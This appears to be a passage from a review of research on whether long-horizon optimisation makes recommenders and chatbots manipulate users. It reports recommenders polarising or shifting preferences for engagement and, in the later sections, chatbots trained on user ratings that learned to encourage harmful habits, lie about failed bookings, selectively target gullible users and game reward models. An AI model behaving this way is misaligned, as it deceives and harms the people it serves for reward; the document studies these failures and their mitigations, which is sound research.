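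The trained policy treated left-wing users in three phases. For roughly the first quarter of the episode it showed them mostly centrist and left-wing articles, which revealed their leaning. In the second quarter it favoured right-wing articles, although these users seldom clicked them. In the second half it showed them left-wing articles, which they were now more likely to click. Right-wing users got the same treatment with left and right swapped. Centrists, whom the recommender could not polarise, mostly got articles they already liked. The same phases appeared with four users who were not in the training set, such as an "extremely left" one with click probabilities of 0.5, 0.05 and 0.05.

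Kasirzadeh and Evans say that a policy engages in user tampering if the same learning process would have produced different recommendations in a world where recommendations had no effect on preferences. They could have tested this directly by switching polarisation off and retraining, but instead they infer tampering from the three phases and from the absence of the middle phase for centrists. The inference is sound enough, since there is no other obvious reason for a policy to spend a quarter of the episode recommending right-wing articles to a user it has already identified as left-wing. They report which sources the policy chose and how many clicks it earned, but not how far each user's opinions moved.

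Kasirzadeh and Evans did not train a myopic policy. One of their two baselines recommends at random, and the other does so for the first third of the episode and then sticks with the source that has the best click rate so far. The second baseline ends up acting greedily, but its ten random picks include about three from the opposing side, so it polarises partisan users too. It got about as many clicks as the trained policy. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying, because repeated training kept producing the tampering policy even though a less manipulative one would have done almost as well.

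A learner with γ = 0 would have no reason to run the middle phase. Once it had identified a left-wing user, it would keep showing left-wing articles. But it would probably still polarise some people by accident at the start. Averaged over the five users, all three sources have the same click rate, 0.22, so a myopic policy has no basis for its first choice and could easily open with an article from the wrong side. The simulation is strong evidence that a long-horizon learner will find and use an incentive to polarise, but it doesn't show how much polarisation a myopic learner would cause.

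Matthew Sparr's master's thesis, *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2022), uses rewards designed to encourage manipulation, to show that a platform could deliberately steer its users' politics. A shorter horizon would not necessarily address this concern, which is about who sets the reward.

### Greedy and predictive recommenders on one opinion model

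*Control Strategies for Recommendation Systems in Social Networks* (Sprenger, De Pasquale and colleagues, 2024) offers a more direct comparison, using control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with steering systems over time. The researchers ran a greedy recommender and a far-sighted one on the same model of opinion. Neither recommender learns. The researchers compute what each should do at every step, so differences in training can't affect the result.

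Each user has an opinion between 0 and 1 on a single topic. The recommender puts out one item at a time for everybody, like a television channel, and the item takes a position u on the same scale. Opinions then change according to

$$x(t+1) = A\,x(t) + B\,u(t) + \Lambda\,x(0),$$

where x lists everyone's opinions. The matrix A describes how much users influence each other, B how much the recommender influences each of them, and Λ how stubbornly each one holds to their initial opinion. People engage more with items close to their own view, so the recommender tries to keep the sum of squared distances between u and the users' opinions as small as possible.

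The greedy recommender minimizes this sum for the present step by recommending the average opinion. The predictive one uses the exact values of A, B and Λ, plans 50 steps ahead and replans at every step. Sprenger and colleagues ran both on 1,000 random networks of 20 users and compared the final opinions with those the users would have settled on without a recommender.

The predictive recommender achieved slightly better engagement every time. The shifts in opinion were also similar. In the most sparsely connected networks, the average user moved by 0.5%, while the largest shift was 92.5% under the predictive recommender and 91.6% under the greedy one. In denser networks, both recommenders shifted people much less.

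Sprenger and colleagues measure each shift as a percentage of the opinion the user would otherwise have held, so the two maximum figures can reflect small absolute changes. A user who moves from 0.02 to 0.0385, for example, has shifted by 92.5%. The figures do support the conclusion that planning made very little difference in typical networks.

Sprenger and colleagues then constructed a case where prediction made more difference. Five moderate users have opinions between 0.59 and 0.83. A sixth user, the radical, has a fixed opinion of 0 and no influence on the others. The predictive recommender pulls the moderates toward the radical's position, because one item can then appeal to all six. It improved the final engagement score by 57% over the greedy recommender and caused a 24.9% larger average shift in opinion.

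The greedy recommender caused most of this damage too. The six starting opinions average 0.585, which is lower than any moderate's opinion, so the greedy recommender's first recommendation pulls every moderate toward the radical. That lowers the average, which makes the next recommendation lower still, and the moderates in this example resist little because they have very little stubbornness. The reported 24.9% implies that the greedy recommender's average shift was about 80% of the predictive one's. Most of the shift came from recommending a single item to everyone, and planning added the rest.

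A recommender that knows exactly who influences whom is also unrealistic. Sprenger and colleagues expect that a predictive recommender with an imperfect model could get less engagement than the greedy one.

Lengthening the horizon further doesn't settle the matter either. Mariano and Frasca (2026), in *Pathological Regimes of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks*, study a recommender that plans over an infinite horizon and includes penalties for polarising people. In their model, engagement is the product of a user's opinion and the recommended position, so strong opinions matched with strong content score highest. They derive a condition on the weights under which the standard guarantees of stability apply. Leaving out one of their penalties, and with the same weights for every user and topic, it reduces to

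$$w_P + w_D > \frac{w_E^2}{4\,w_X},$$

where $w_E$ is the weight on engagement, $w_P$ the penalty on polarisation, $w_D$ the penalty on moving opinions away from where they would settle by themselves, and $w_X$ the penalty on forceful recommendations. Doubling the weight on engagement therefore requires four times as much weight on the two opinion penalties. When the condition fails, the best policy for the stated objective can be one that drives opinions off without limit. Real opinions can't grow without limit, so this is better taken as a warning about the objective than as a forecast. Mariano and Frasca have no greedy arm, so their result doesn't show whether a short-sighted recommender with the same weights would do better.

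### Drift without any planning

Most recommenders in use may not plan at all. In *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026) write that reinforcement-learning recommenders are largely experimental and not yet widely deployed. Kasirzadeh and Evans, however, say that platforms such as Facebook have begun to integrate them. The usual method is to show the items with the highest predicted scores, but Carroll and colleagues argue that repeated retraining can give even this method a longer effective horizon.

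De Pasquale and colleagues show that such a rule can shift users' opinions even in a very simple model. A user's opinion x lies between 0 and 1. The recommender shows content at position 1 if x is above 0.5 and at position 0 otherwise, and each recommendation moves the user's opinion a fraction α of the way toward the content shown. If α = 0.1, two users who start at 0.45 and 0.55 are at about 0.05 and 0.95 after 20 recommendations. The gap between them grows from 0.1 to about 0.9, although the recommender only matches content to each user's current leaning.

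Replacing some recommendations with random content limits the effect. If one recommendation in five is random, the average position shown to the higher user is 0.9, so their opinion hovers around 0.9 instead of approaching 1. The lower user's opinion hovers around 0.1 for the same reason, so the two remain far apart. In simulations with 100 users, De Pasquale and colleagues found that more random content reduced polarisation but also engagement. They acknowledge that engagement in their model depends only on agreement, whereas real people also click on things that enrage them.

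Greedy recommendation doesn't always polarise users in simulation. *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System* (2025) reports 50 runs at each value of a parameter α, with two kinds of starting opinions. Engagement rose with α, but for one of the two kinds, the population ended up less polarised and less radicalised than it began, and these reductions were larger at higher α.

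The idea that recommenders can narrow tastes without planning is older than most of the work on incentives. Chaney and colleagues (2018) studied recommenders that train repeatedly on data shaped by their own recommendations. Mariano and Frasca cite that study for the finding that such training can reduce both diversity and long-run usefulness to users. They also cite Jiang and colleagues (2019) for the claim that preferences can drift toward extreme content when a recommender maximizes short-term engagement and explores too little. Mansoury and colleagues (2020) studied feedback loops. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) describes their study as formalizing how sustained exposure shapes preferences rather than merely reflecting them.

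Barlacchi and colleagues' own simulation is more realistic. It starts from actual purchases by 1,021 Amazon customers and listening by 366 users of the music service Last.fm, and it covers eight recommendation algorithms. It simulates 24 months and retrains the algorithms after each one. The researchers also vary the adoption rate, the probability that a user picks from the recommended list instead of choosing independently.

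Each person's consumption became less diverse over time in every condition, including when the adoption rate was zero and users ignored recommendations altogether. At least some of the narrowing must therefore come from the rule for independent choices, which draws 40% of the options from things the person has consumed before and another 40% from whatever is generally popular. At the start, higher adoption went with more diverse individual consumption.

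The recommenders' effect is clearer across the population. The Gini coefficient measures how unevenly sales are spread across products, from 0 when every product sells equally to nearly 1 when a few products make up all the sales. On the Amazon data, it rose from 0.71 without recommendations to 0.95 when everyone followed an algorithm called SpectralCF. The overlap between customers' purchases more than doubled under SpectralCF and two other algorithms. On Last.fm, both effects were mild. These results measure what people bought and played, which can change without any change in what they like.

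## A direct test of preference shift in a recommender

What people buy and play is only indirect evidence of what they like, but in a simulation, researchers can observe preferences directly. Carroll and colleagues did this in their 2022 experiment, *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. They trained one recommender with γ = 0 and another with γ = 0.99, using the same learning algorithm and the same population of simulated users. This isolates the effect of horizon on a learning recommender, which none of the simulations described so far does.

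### Preferences as directions on a circle

Each item of content and each user's preference is a point on a circle. A user's engagement with an item is the cosine of the angle between the item and the user's preference. It is 1 for a perfect match, 0 at a right angle and −1 for an item on the opposite side of the circle. The directions have no fixed meaning, but Carroll and colleagues label two parts of the scale "sensationalized news" and "dry journalism" in their conference slides.

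At each step the recommender shows a slate, which is a mix of items. It has six slates to choose from, each centred on a different direction with a standard deviation of 60°. The user then has to pick one item. The probability of picking item x is

$$P(x \mid s, u) \propto s(x)\, e^{\beta \cos(x-u)},$$

where s(x) is the item's share of the slate and u is the user's current preference. The number β describes how reliably users pick what they like. If it were zero, they would pick from the slate at random.

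Carroll and colleagues made β depend on where a user's preference lies. It has two peaks, 1 at 80° and 4 at 270°, so users near 270° are much more predictable. If a slate contains every kind of item in equal proportion, the choice rule gives an average engagement of about 0.45 for a user at 80° and 0.86 for a user at 270°, because the second user seldom picks something they dislike. If the slate is centred exactly on each user's preference, the averages are closer, at about 0.74 and 0.89.

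A recommender can therefore raise its score by moving users toward 270°. Users start near 130°, with a standard deviation of 20°, much closer to the less rewarding peak. Carroll and colleagues point out that engagement is not the same as value to the user, so users who end up at 270° aren't necessarily better off.

### How the users change their minds

The rule for changing preferences comes from economics. Bernheim, Braghieri and colleagues (2021), in *A Theory of Chosen Preferences*, propose that people adopt worldviews partly by considering how future outcomes would look from their present worldview and from the one they might adopt. In the simulation, a user with preference u gives each possible new preference u′ the value

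$$V(u') = \mathbb{E}\left[\lambda \cos(x-u) + (1-\lambda)\cos(x-u')\right],$$

where x is the item they would expect to pick next if they adopted u′. The higher the value, the more likely the user is to adopt that preference. Carroll and colleagues set λ to 0.9. They describe λ as capturing how open users are to change, but in their formula, as in the original by Bernheim and colleagues, it is the weight on the present worldview. A value of 0.9 makes these users rather set in their ways.

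Users also guess what the recommender will show them next. They expect an exaggerated version of the slate they just saw, in which each item's share is proportional to the cube of its current share. For example, after a bell-shaped slate with a standard deviation of 60°, they expect one with a standard deviation of about 35°. This is meant to represent availability bias, the tendency to judge things as more likely when they come easily to mind.

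This lets a narrow feed change users' preferences by taking away items they would otherwise go on enjoying. Suppose a user at 130° always picks the item that suits them best. If they expect to see items at both 130° and 190°, keeping their preference is worth 1, while adopting 190° is worth 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.55, because they would then pick items they only half like at present. If they expect only items at 190°, keeping their preference is worth 0.5 and switching is still worth 0.55, so switching is slightly better.

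With a recommender that shows all content in equal proportion, users drift toward 80°, even though they would be easier to please at 270°. Under the formula, for a user at 130° who expects such a mixed feed, adopting 80° has a value of about 0.30 and adopting 270° about −0.51, because most of what they would pick at 270° is content they dislike now. A recommender probably has to lead users to 270° in stages, which makes this a useful test of horizon.

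### Three scores for the same choices

Carroll and colleagues scored the items that users picked in three ways:

- under the preferences the user had at the moment of picking;
- under the preferences the user started with;
- under the preferences the user would have had by then with a random recommender.

The first score is ordinary engagement. The other two judge the same items by preferences that the trained recommender has not influenced.

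These scores are based on "safe shifts", which are preference changes that Carroll and colleagues trust not to be especially harmful. They flag a recommender for investigation if the preferences it induces differ greatly from those under safe shifts, and they don't try to say which changes in a person are good. One candidate safe shift is no change at all, which they call very crude. The other is the natural preference shift that happens under a random recommender. They accept that the list is incomplete, so the method will sometimes flag a harmless recommender.

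The distance from a safe course is the engagement lost when the safe preferences replace the actual ones:

$$D = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[r_t(u_t) - r_t(u_t^{\text{safe}})\right].$$

Here r is the engagement with the item picked at step t. D depends on which items the user picked as well as on how far the user's preferences moved. Suppose a user's preference has moved from 130° to 190° and the user picks an item at 160°. The item is 30° from both the old preference and the new one, so it scores 0.87 under both, and D is zero for that step even though the preference shifted by 60°. A large D is good evidence that a recommender's success depends on changed preferences, but a small D does not prove that preferences stayed the same.

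### The myopic and long-horizon results

The researchers trained both recommenders with proximal policy optimization, a standard reinforcement-learning method. Both had a memory of the interaction so far. To speed up training, the researchers also gave them estimates of the user's initial preferences, current preferences and natural preference shift, which a real platform would not have in this form. The recommenders differed only in their discount factor. Sessions in the dataset are ten steps long, and at γ = 0.99 a reward nine steps away still has 91% of its weight, so the last click counts almost as much as the first in training the long-horizon recommender.

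The results below come from what the paper calls oracle conditions, in which the recommenders trained directly on the true simulated users and the researchers calculated the scores with full knowledge of the rules those users follow. The researchers also tried training inside a simulator learned from data, and estimating preferences with a wrong choice rule. Each figure is a total over a session, averaged over 1,000 sessions. The rows add up to slightly different totals than the sums shown because of rounding.

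| Score | Myopic (γ = 0) | Long-horizon (γ = 0.99) |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement under current preferences | 5.71 | 7.49 |
| Same choices under initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 |
| Same choices under random-recommender preferences | 2.01 | −1.09 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 |

The long-horizon recommender is clearly better if judged by engagement alone. Its total score for how well the items users picked suited them at the time was 7.49, 31% more than the myopic recommender's 5.71. If these sessions also lasted ten steps, it averaged about 0.75 per item out of a possible 1.

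The second row scores the recommended items by the users' original preferences. The myopic recommender's items total 1.99, so the users would have mildly liked them on the whole. The long-horizon recommender's items total −0.08. Early items that the users would have liked probably cancelled out later ones that they would have disliked, though a total near zero could also mean that every item was irrelevant to them.

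The third row shows scores under the preferences these users would have developed with a random recommender. Under those preferences, the myopic recommender's items score 2.01 and the long-horizon recommender's items score −1.09, which means the users would, on balance, have disliked the long-horizon recommender's items. The long-horizon score is lower than under initial preferences because users of the random recommender drift toward 80°, almost directly opposite 270°.

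The sum is the researchers' stand-in for true value. They argue that using current engagement alone assigns zero value to changing someone, which is surely wrong, and that adding the other scores hedges between several reasonable definitions of true value. The equal weights are arbitrary, but the ranking here doesn't depend much on them. Engagement would need almost three times the weight of each of the other scores before the long-horizon recommender came out ahead.

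The myopic recommender also shifted users' preferences. In plots of preferences over time, the long-horizon recommender drove them far from where they started and concentrated them in one region. The myopic recommender had the same kind of effect, though much less pronounced, and also pushed preferences away from where they would have drifted under random recommendations. Setting γ to 0 roughly halved the points lost when the recommender's choices are scored under users' initial preferences instead of their current ones, from 7.57 for the long-horizon recommender to 3.72 for the myopic one.

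The remaining half is a side effect. The myopic recommender shows whichever slate will do best now, but users also infer from that slate what they will see next, and they adapt to it. Under the rule they follow, users favor predictable preferences because they expect higher engagement from them, so they can drift toward such preferences without any recommender planning it.

The size of the difference may not carry over to other settings. The experiment covers two discount factors and one group of users who all start with similar preferences, and Carroll and colleagues designed the setup to elicit manipulation. The standard errors are all below 0.1, but they reflect variation between sessions, not between training runs.

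### Training against the shift

Carroll and colleagues then changed what the recommenders were trained to maximize. The new objective subtracts part of each distance from engagement:

$$r_t(u_t) - \nu_1\left[r_t(u_t) - r_t(u_0)\right] - \nu_2\left[r_t(u_t) - r_t(u_t^{\text{rnd}})\right].$$

They gave the three scores equal weight (ν₁ = ν₂ = 1/3), so the objective is a third of the sum in the table. They again trained one recommender at γ = 0 and one at γ = 0.99.

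| Score | Myopic, penalized | Long-horizon, penalized |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement under current preferences | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Same choices under initial preferences | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Same choices under random-recommender preferences | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 12.90 | 16.05 |

The long-horizon recommender now does better on both measures of shift and on the sum, reversing the earlier order. In the plots, its users stay closer to their initial preferences and to the natural course.

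A longer horizon helps here because the recommender is trained to suit three versions of each user: the current one, the original one and the one a random recommender would have produced. One item can suit all three as long as they stay close together. Keeping them close requires planning ahead, since the slate shown now affects how far apart they will be later. The myopic recommender is not rewarded for doing this, so it picks the slate that best suits the three versions at the moment, however far they have already diverged. Carroll and colleagues describe the resulting behaviour as somewhat arbitrary.

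This result was partly expected because the penalized recommenders were trained on the sum, and a longer horizon usually increases training reward. A higher sum is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. Comparing the two long-horizon recommenders is more informative. Both had γ = 0.99, but the items one chose scored −0.08 under users' initial preferences, while the other's scored 6.21. The long horizon made the first recommender better at exploiting changes in users' preferences and the second better at avoiding them.

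Penalizing the shift cut the long-horizon recommender's engagement from 7.49 to 5.28, a drop of 30%. Carroll and colleagues call this a slight expense, but a company that sells advertising might disagree. The myopic recommender's engagement rose from 5.71 to 6.20. This is possible because a myopic recommender maximizes immediate engagement rather than the total over the session, and the penalty may lead it to choices that leave users easier to please later. Of the four recommenders, the penalized myopic one came second on both engagement and the sum, which might make it the easiest for a platform to accept.

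In the table, the penalized long-horizon recommender has a negative distance from initial preferences, because the items its users picked score higher under their initial preferences (6.21) than under their current ones (5.28). This is odd but partly expected, since two thirds of the objective's weight is on preferences the user does not currently have. A recommender can therefore do well on this objective while partly disregarding what people want now.

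### Is random recommendation a fair picture of natural change?

Carroll and colleagues would like to know how a person's preferences would develop if that person could see and process all available content and had full control over the outcome. No such data exist, so they approximate this with random slates of recommendations, which at least remove the recommender's power to select.

But a random feed depends on what content is available. This isn't a problem in the simulation, because content is spread evenly around the circle. If four fifths of a real platform's uploads were sensational, a random recommender would show people sensational content four fifths of the time, and any effect on their preferences would count as natural. A recommender that protected users from the sensational content would be penalized for interfering.

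A random recommender is also an odd stand-in for having no recommender, because people who got no recommendations would search, ask their friends or do something else. The simulated users have to pick an item at every step, which Carroll and colleagues concede is unrealistic, though they note that each slate could include an option to pick nothing. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (Mollabagher, 2025) models users who cut down their use of a platform to limit how far it shifts their opinions. If real people do this, a simulation in which users can't cut down probably overstates how far any recommender, including the random one, shifts their preferences.

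None of this undermines the comparison between horizons. Among the unpenalized recommenders, the long-horizon one looks worse than the myopic one whether the baseline is random recommendation or the users' starting point. The choice of baseline matters much more in penalized training, where it becomes part of the training objective. Natural preference shift seems defensible as a way to flag recommenders for closer inspection, but using it as a training target needs more justification than calling it "natural".

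Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, object to it on different grounds. They find the idea of penalizing the wrong kind of shift promising, but write that "the execution is lacking" because no such baseline accounts for whether users welcome the change. One of the researchers dislikes mushrooms but would like to like them. Penalizing a recommender for causing that shift would leave the user with a preference they would rather lose. They argue that what matters is people's meta-preferences, meaning their preferences about their own preferences, together with their views on how those preferences may be changed.

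Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender could predict the effect of an item and ask the user's permission before showing it, much as film classifications warn viewers about content. This would handle the mushroom case well, but the recommender would still need to predict reliably how each item changes each person, which is also the hard part of Carroll and colleagues' method. Ashton and Franklin also acknowledge that a recommender might learn to change the user's meta-preferences first and then get permission for everything else.

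### Later alternatives to the 2022 objective

By 2024 Carroll and colleagues were themselves critical of this approach. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* compares eight objectives for systems that can influence people, including one that scores everything by the preferences a person would have developed naturally. They find that using this objective means giving up on helping people improve on the course they would have taken anyway, and that it can still reward a system for influencing them.

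The second fault is surprising: the objective can reward an assistant for changing a person's preferences even though it judges outcomes by preferences the assistant has not influenced. They illustrate this with an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. Left alone, he keeps the ambition but never acts on it. An assistant that judges outcomes by these natural preferences will push him to become a poet. Once he is one, he hates it and scores every further step at −10. The assistant keeps pushing because it still goes by the preferences he would have had if he had never written anything.

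The 2022 objective offers some protection against this because a third of its weight is on what the user wants now, and Derek's misery would count there. Whether that would be enough depends on the numbers.

Scoring by initial preferences can also go wrong. If Bob, the user from the conspiracy example, is already a conspiracy theorist when the system first learns what he likes, the system will keep showing him conspiracy content and will pull him back if he starts to lose interest.

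Among the alternatives, Carroll and colleagues propose allowing influence only if every version of the person that could result would rate the system's behavior at least as highly as doing nothing. This rules out turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist and pushing Derek into poetry. It also rules out nearly everything else when those versions disagree, so doing nothing is often the only policy that passes. A fully myopic objective is another of the eight alternatives, and they object to it partly because it makes a system less capable.

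Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, build on the 2024 paper and return to the idea of a baseline. Their proposal limits how far a policy π may move people from where a reference policy π₀ would have taken them. At each time t they measure

$$\Delta(t) = d\left(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\right),$$

where θ is the person's preferences and d is some measure of distance. One limit applies to Δ at each step and another to its total over time. A designer would therefore set a budget for influence, whereas the 2022 objective lets a recommender cause any amount of shift if the gain in engagement is large enough.

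This also compares the preferences themselves instead of scoring items under them, so it would detect the shift from 130° to 190° that D can miss. But because it compares averages, it could show no influence from a policy that was equally likely to push someone in either of two opposite directions.

Kanwal and Tran allow reference policies other than a random or inactive one. They suggest that a human tutor might be the right comparison for an educational system. They also say that a no-intervention baseline is inadequate if people's existing preferences are already tied to harm, as in addiction or discrimination, because leaving those preferences alone is not neutral. This seems right, and it means someone has to choose a baseline for each use. Their paper is a theoretical sketch with no trained recommenders, so it doesn't show how a myopic and a long-horizon policy would compare under such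 limits.

### Comparisons that count only engagement

Work on long-horizon recommenders for industry often uses only the first of the three scores. *RecoMind* (2025) compares a reinforcement-learning video recommender with a one-step greedy one over 100,000 simulated sessions. The greedy recommender ranks videos by how likely the user is to save them, which matches the other recommender's reward, so the comparison is fair in that important respect. The long-horizon recommender got 9.1% more views of at least ten seconds. This measure and the other three, which count videos watched, saved and hidden, show how users reacted but not what they came to prefer. In the 2022 experiment, a count of this kind would have ranked the unpenalized long-horizon recommender first.

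Tests on real users have the same limitation. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), live tests of reinforcement learning in YouTube's recommender changed watch time by less than one percent. Those tests compared successive components of the system against a control that was also being updated. The gains are much smaller than the 31% in the simulation. Watch time also doesn't show whether users' preferences changed.

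## Language models trained on the feedback of simulated users

A recommender usually needs many steps to change what someone likes, whereas a chatbot can game its feedback within a single reply. Williams and colleagues trained a chatbot on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in conversations of one or two turns, and it learned to encourage drug use, lie about bookings and nudge users into harmful choices.

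### From ratings to a new policy

They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that its developer, Meta, had already trained to avoid harmful answers. Each round of training had five steps:

1. The chatbot talks to many simulated users, each with a different problem or request.
2. A second language model plays the user and rates each reply from 1 to 10.
3. The researchers average the ratings within each conversation.
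4. They treat the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down.
5. They train the chatbot to make the replies in thumbs-up conversations more likely and those in thumbs-down conversations less likely.

For the last step they used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which learns from separate good and bad examples and doesn't need pairs of answers to the same question. They repeated the rounds until the ratings stopped rising.

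Every reply in a selected conversation gets the same label. In a one-turn conversation, the label depends only on that reply's rating, so the training is myopic at the level of replies. With two turns, the first reply also gets credit for the second rating, so the optimization horizon is two replies.

| Setting | Turns | Situation | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | 1 | The user is tempted by a harmful habit, such as gambling or drug use | To encourage the habit |
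| Political questions | 1 | The user's question reveals their political views | To agree strongly, however extreme the views |
| Booking assistance | 2 | The booking tool fails, but the user can't see the error | To claim success, or to steer the user away from booking |
| Advice on actions | 2 | The user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | To leave out the drawbacks, so that more users go ahead |

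These behaviours appeared within a few rounds and then became more extreme. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a lottery habit wonders about taking medication from work and selling it to pay for tickets. The trained chatbot calls this plan clever and advises her to keep an eye on the inventory so nobody notices. Williams and colleagues found the same pattern in Google's Gemma-2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

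The one-turn settings are the clearest evidence against relying on myopic training. The simulated users in therapy talk want encouragement and reward it immediately, so a model that learns to encourage them is reward hacking in a single step, and setting γ to 0 would not prevent it.

Lying about a booking is also rewarded immediately. The researchers tried to stop it by having another language model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations from the training data. Its input included the failed bookings, and its instructions classed hiding an error from the user as deception. The chatbot stopped lying but learned to talk users out of booking, for example by questioning whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

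Only the advice setting gives the chatbot a clear reason to influence what happens between turns. After the first reply, a language model estimates the probability that the user will go ahead with the harmful action, and the simulation uses that probability to draw the outcome at random. Users who go ahead have a good experience and tend to rate the next reply higher. Crediting the first reply with both ratings therefore gives the chatbot a control incentive over the user's decision, which a myopic chatbot would lack.

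Williams and colleagues did not train a myopic version for comparison, so it is unclear how much of the nudging the second rating caused. Some users may have liked the encouragement as soon as they read it. The researchers also concede that it is unrealistic for harmful actions to lead reliably to better ratings. They aimed to show that such behaviour can emerge, not to estimate how common it would be.

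### Targeting 2% of users

At first, every simulated user was gameable. That assumption is reasonable for booking, where nobody can see the error, but not for therapy, where many people would value an honest answer. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy experiment with a mix of gameable and non-gameable users. Background notes described the gameable users as gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent people who made their own decisions.

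Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving nearly everyone else appropriate advice. Encouraging harmful habits in all users would lose more in ratings from the 98% than it gained from the 2%, but a chatbot that can tell the two groups apart gets high ratings from both. On standard tests for flattery and toxic language, the chatbot trained with 2% gameable users scored the same as the original model.

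In further runs, half the users were gameable, and the notes distinguished them from the others only by favourite colour. The chatbot still learned to target the gameable users, who liked red, and did so faster than when they were described as gullible in the notes. The researchers suggest that a warning about gullibility may have made the original model more careful.

They also removed the notes and left only faint clues in the user's opening message. The chatbot struggled to tell the groups apart with one turn but had no trouble with two. When the opening messages were identical, so that only the rest of the conversation could reveal who was gameable, the chatbot behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of conversations with the others.

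A second turn gives the chatbot more information as well as a longer horizon, so this result alone doesn't show that a longer horizon leads to more manipulation. A myopic chatbot could also use the user's response to its first reply to choose a second reply that gets a better rating. It would only lack a reason to probe the user with its first reply, for example by asking a question that gets slightly less approval but reveals whether the user is gameable. To separate the two effects, an experimenter would have to keep the conversation at two turns and change only whether the first reply gets credit for the second rating.

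### The ten-step runs

Williams and colleagues also tried horizons of up to ten steps in exploratory experiments. Training was unstable, and they saw no significant increase in harmful behaviour compared with horizons of one or two steps. They suggest that their training method was not a good enough optimizer for longer conversations.

Their explanation is plausible. Their method would give all ten replies the same label, based on the average of ten ratings. If the ratings varied independently and by similar amounts, each reply would account for only a tenth of the variation in the conversation's score. A reply that the user liked could easily end up in a thumbs-down conversation because of the other nine. In Krueger and colleagues' terms, there may have been an incentive to manipulate that the learner could not pursue.

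There may also have been little room for harm to increase. After short-horizon training, the rate of harmful replies to gameable users reached 100% on the worst therapy topics, so a longer horizon could not raise it there. A longer horizon might still produce a different kind of manipulation, such as making the user dependent on the chatbot over several turns, but detecting that would require a different measure.

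Another possibility is that planning ahead had no benefit with these simulated users. It helps only if an early reply changes the user in a way that affects later ratings. In Carroll and colleagues' 2022 recommender experiment, users' preferences carried over from step to step. If the users in the ten-step runs mostly judged each reply on its own, the best policy would have been to flatter them every time, which a myopic policy would also do.

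The null result is therefore very weak evidence that long horizons are safe for chatbots, and it isn't evidence that they are dangerous. Williams and colleagues expect manipulation to become more effective as long-horizon training improves, all else equal. That seems likely if users never discover the harm. But if they discover it during the conversation and lower their ratings, a longer horizon could discourage some of the manipulation, as it did in Carroll and colleagues' clickbait example.

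### Training on one reply or four

A later experiment compares short and longer training using a stronger model and a more stable method. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained a counselling chatbot to score well with a reward model, a program that predicts which replies people would prefer. The reward model was trained on clinical psychologists' judgements. To check whether the chatbot was really improving, they used MindEval, a separate benchmark in which a language model rates simulated counselling sessions from 1 to 6.

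In the single-turn version, the chatbot wrote one reply to an existing conversation and the reward model scored it. The reward kept rising over 200 training steps, but the benchmark score peaked at 3.69 and then fell to an average of 3.39 near the end. The share of replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%, and a counsellor who opens most replies the same way sounds mechanical.

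Baldo and colleagues propose a remedy that also produces a list of exploits. Every five steps, another language model reviews a sample of replies and may write a penalty for a bad habit that the reward model seems to reward. A judge then checks each new reply for these habits and subtracts 0.5 from the reward for each one it finds. With these penalties, the single-turn version scored 3.84 on the benchmark near the end of training.

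In the multi-turn version, the chatbot wrote up to four replies, with a language model playing the patient in between. The reward model scored each reply, and training credited every reply with the average score. Without penalties, the benchmark score again rose and then declined while the reward kept climbing. The penalty-writing model listed 13 bad habits, compared with 20 in the single-turn version. Both lists include asking several questions at once, offering the patient a choice of ready-made answers, and repeating at length what the patient has just said.

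This result would be expected if most of the exploits work within a single reply. A habit that raises the score of each of four replies by some amount raises their average by the same amount, so training over the longer horizon doesn't discourage it. Repetition might have been an exception, since the researchers thought the reward model might give a fourth "Okay" a lower score once its input included the first three, but the benchmark score still fell with multi-turn training.

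The comparison shows that extending the horizon to four replies does not stop the chatbot from gaming the reward model. It is less informative about whether a longer horizon adds new kinds of gaming, because the multi-turn version also requires the chatbot to continue conversations that already contain its own bad habits. The reward also reflects what psychologists prefer, not what the patient thinks, so the chatbot gets no direct reward for pleasing or misleading the patient.

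The method for finding exploits is also poorly suited to multi-step ones. Its instructions are to find flaws that a judge can recognize in a single reply, so a strategy spread over four replies, each unremarkable on its own, would probably not appear on either list. Two of the multi-turn penalties concern unearned or exaggerated praise, which seems closer to manipulation, but a single-turn run with a retrained reward model also produced a penalty for praising the patient's insights.

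Baldo and colleagues retrained the reward model on about 15,000 extra comparisons that targeted the known exploits. The chatbot then learned mostly different exploits, and its benchmark score again rose and then fell. Both single-turn runs had a horizon of one reply, so the remaining problem lay in the feedback.

### Could researchers repeat the ten-step test now?

Training methods for long conversations have improved a good deal since 2024. *UserRL* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trained models with four and eight billion parameters on conversations of up to 16 turns with simulated users. The tasks included planning trips, guessing what a user had in mind and persuading a user to change their position. The smaller model's average score across eight tasks rose from 0.29 before training to 0.53 after.

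Two of their findings are directly relevant to the ten-step runs. Models first trained on examples of good conversations kept improving during reinforcement learning, while models trained with reinforcement learning from the start soon stopped improving. Williams and colleagues started from an ordinary chat model, which may have made long conversations harder to learn from.

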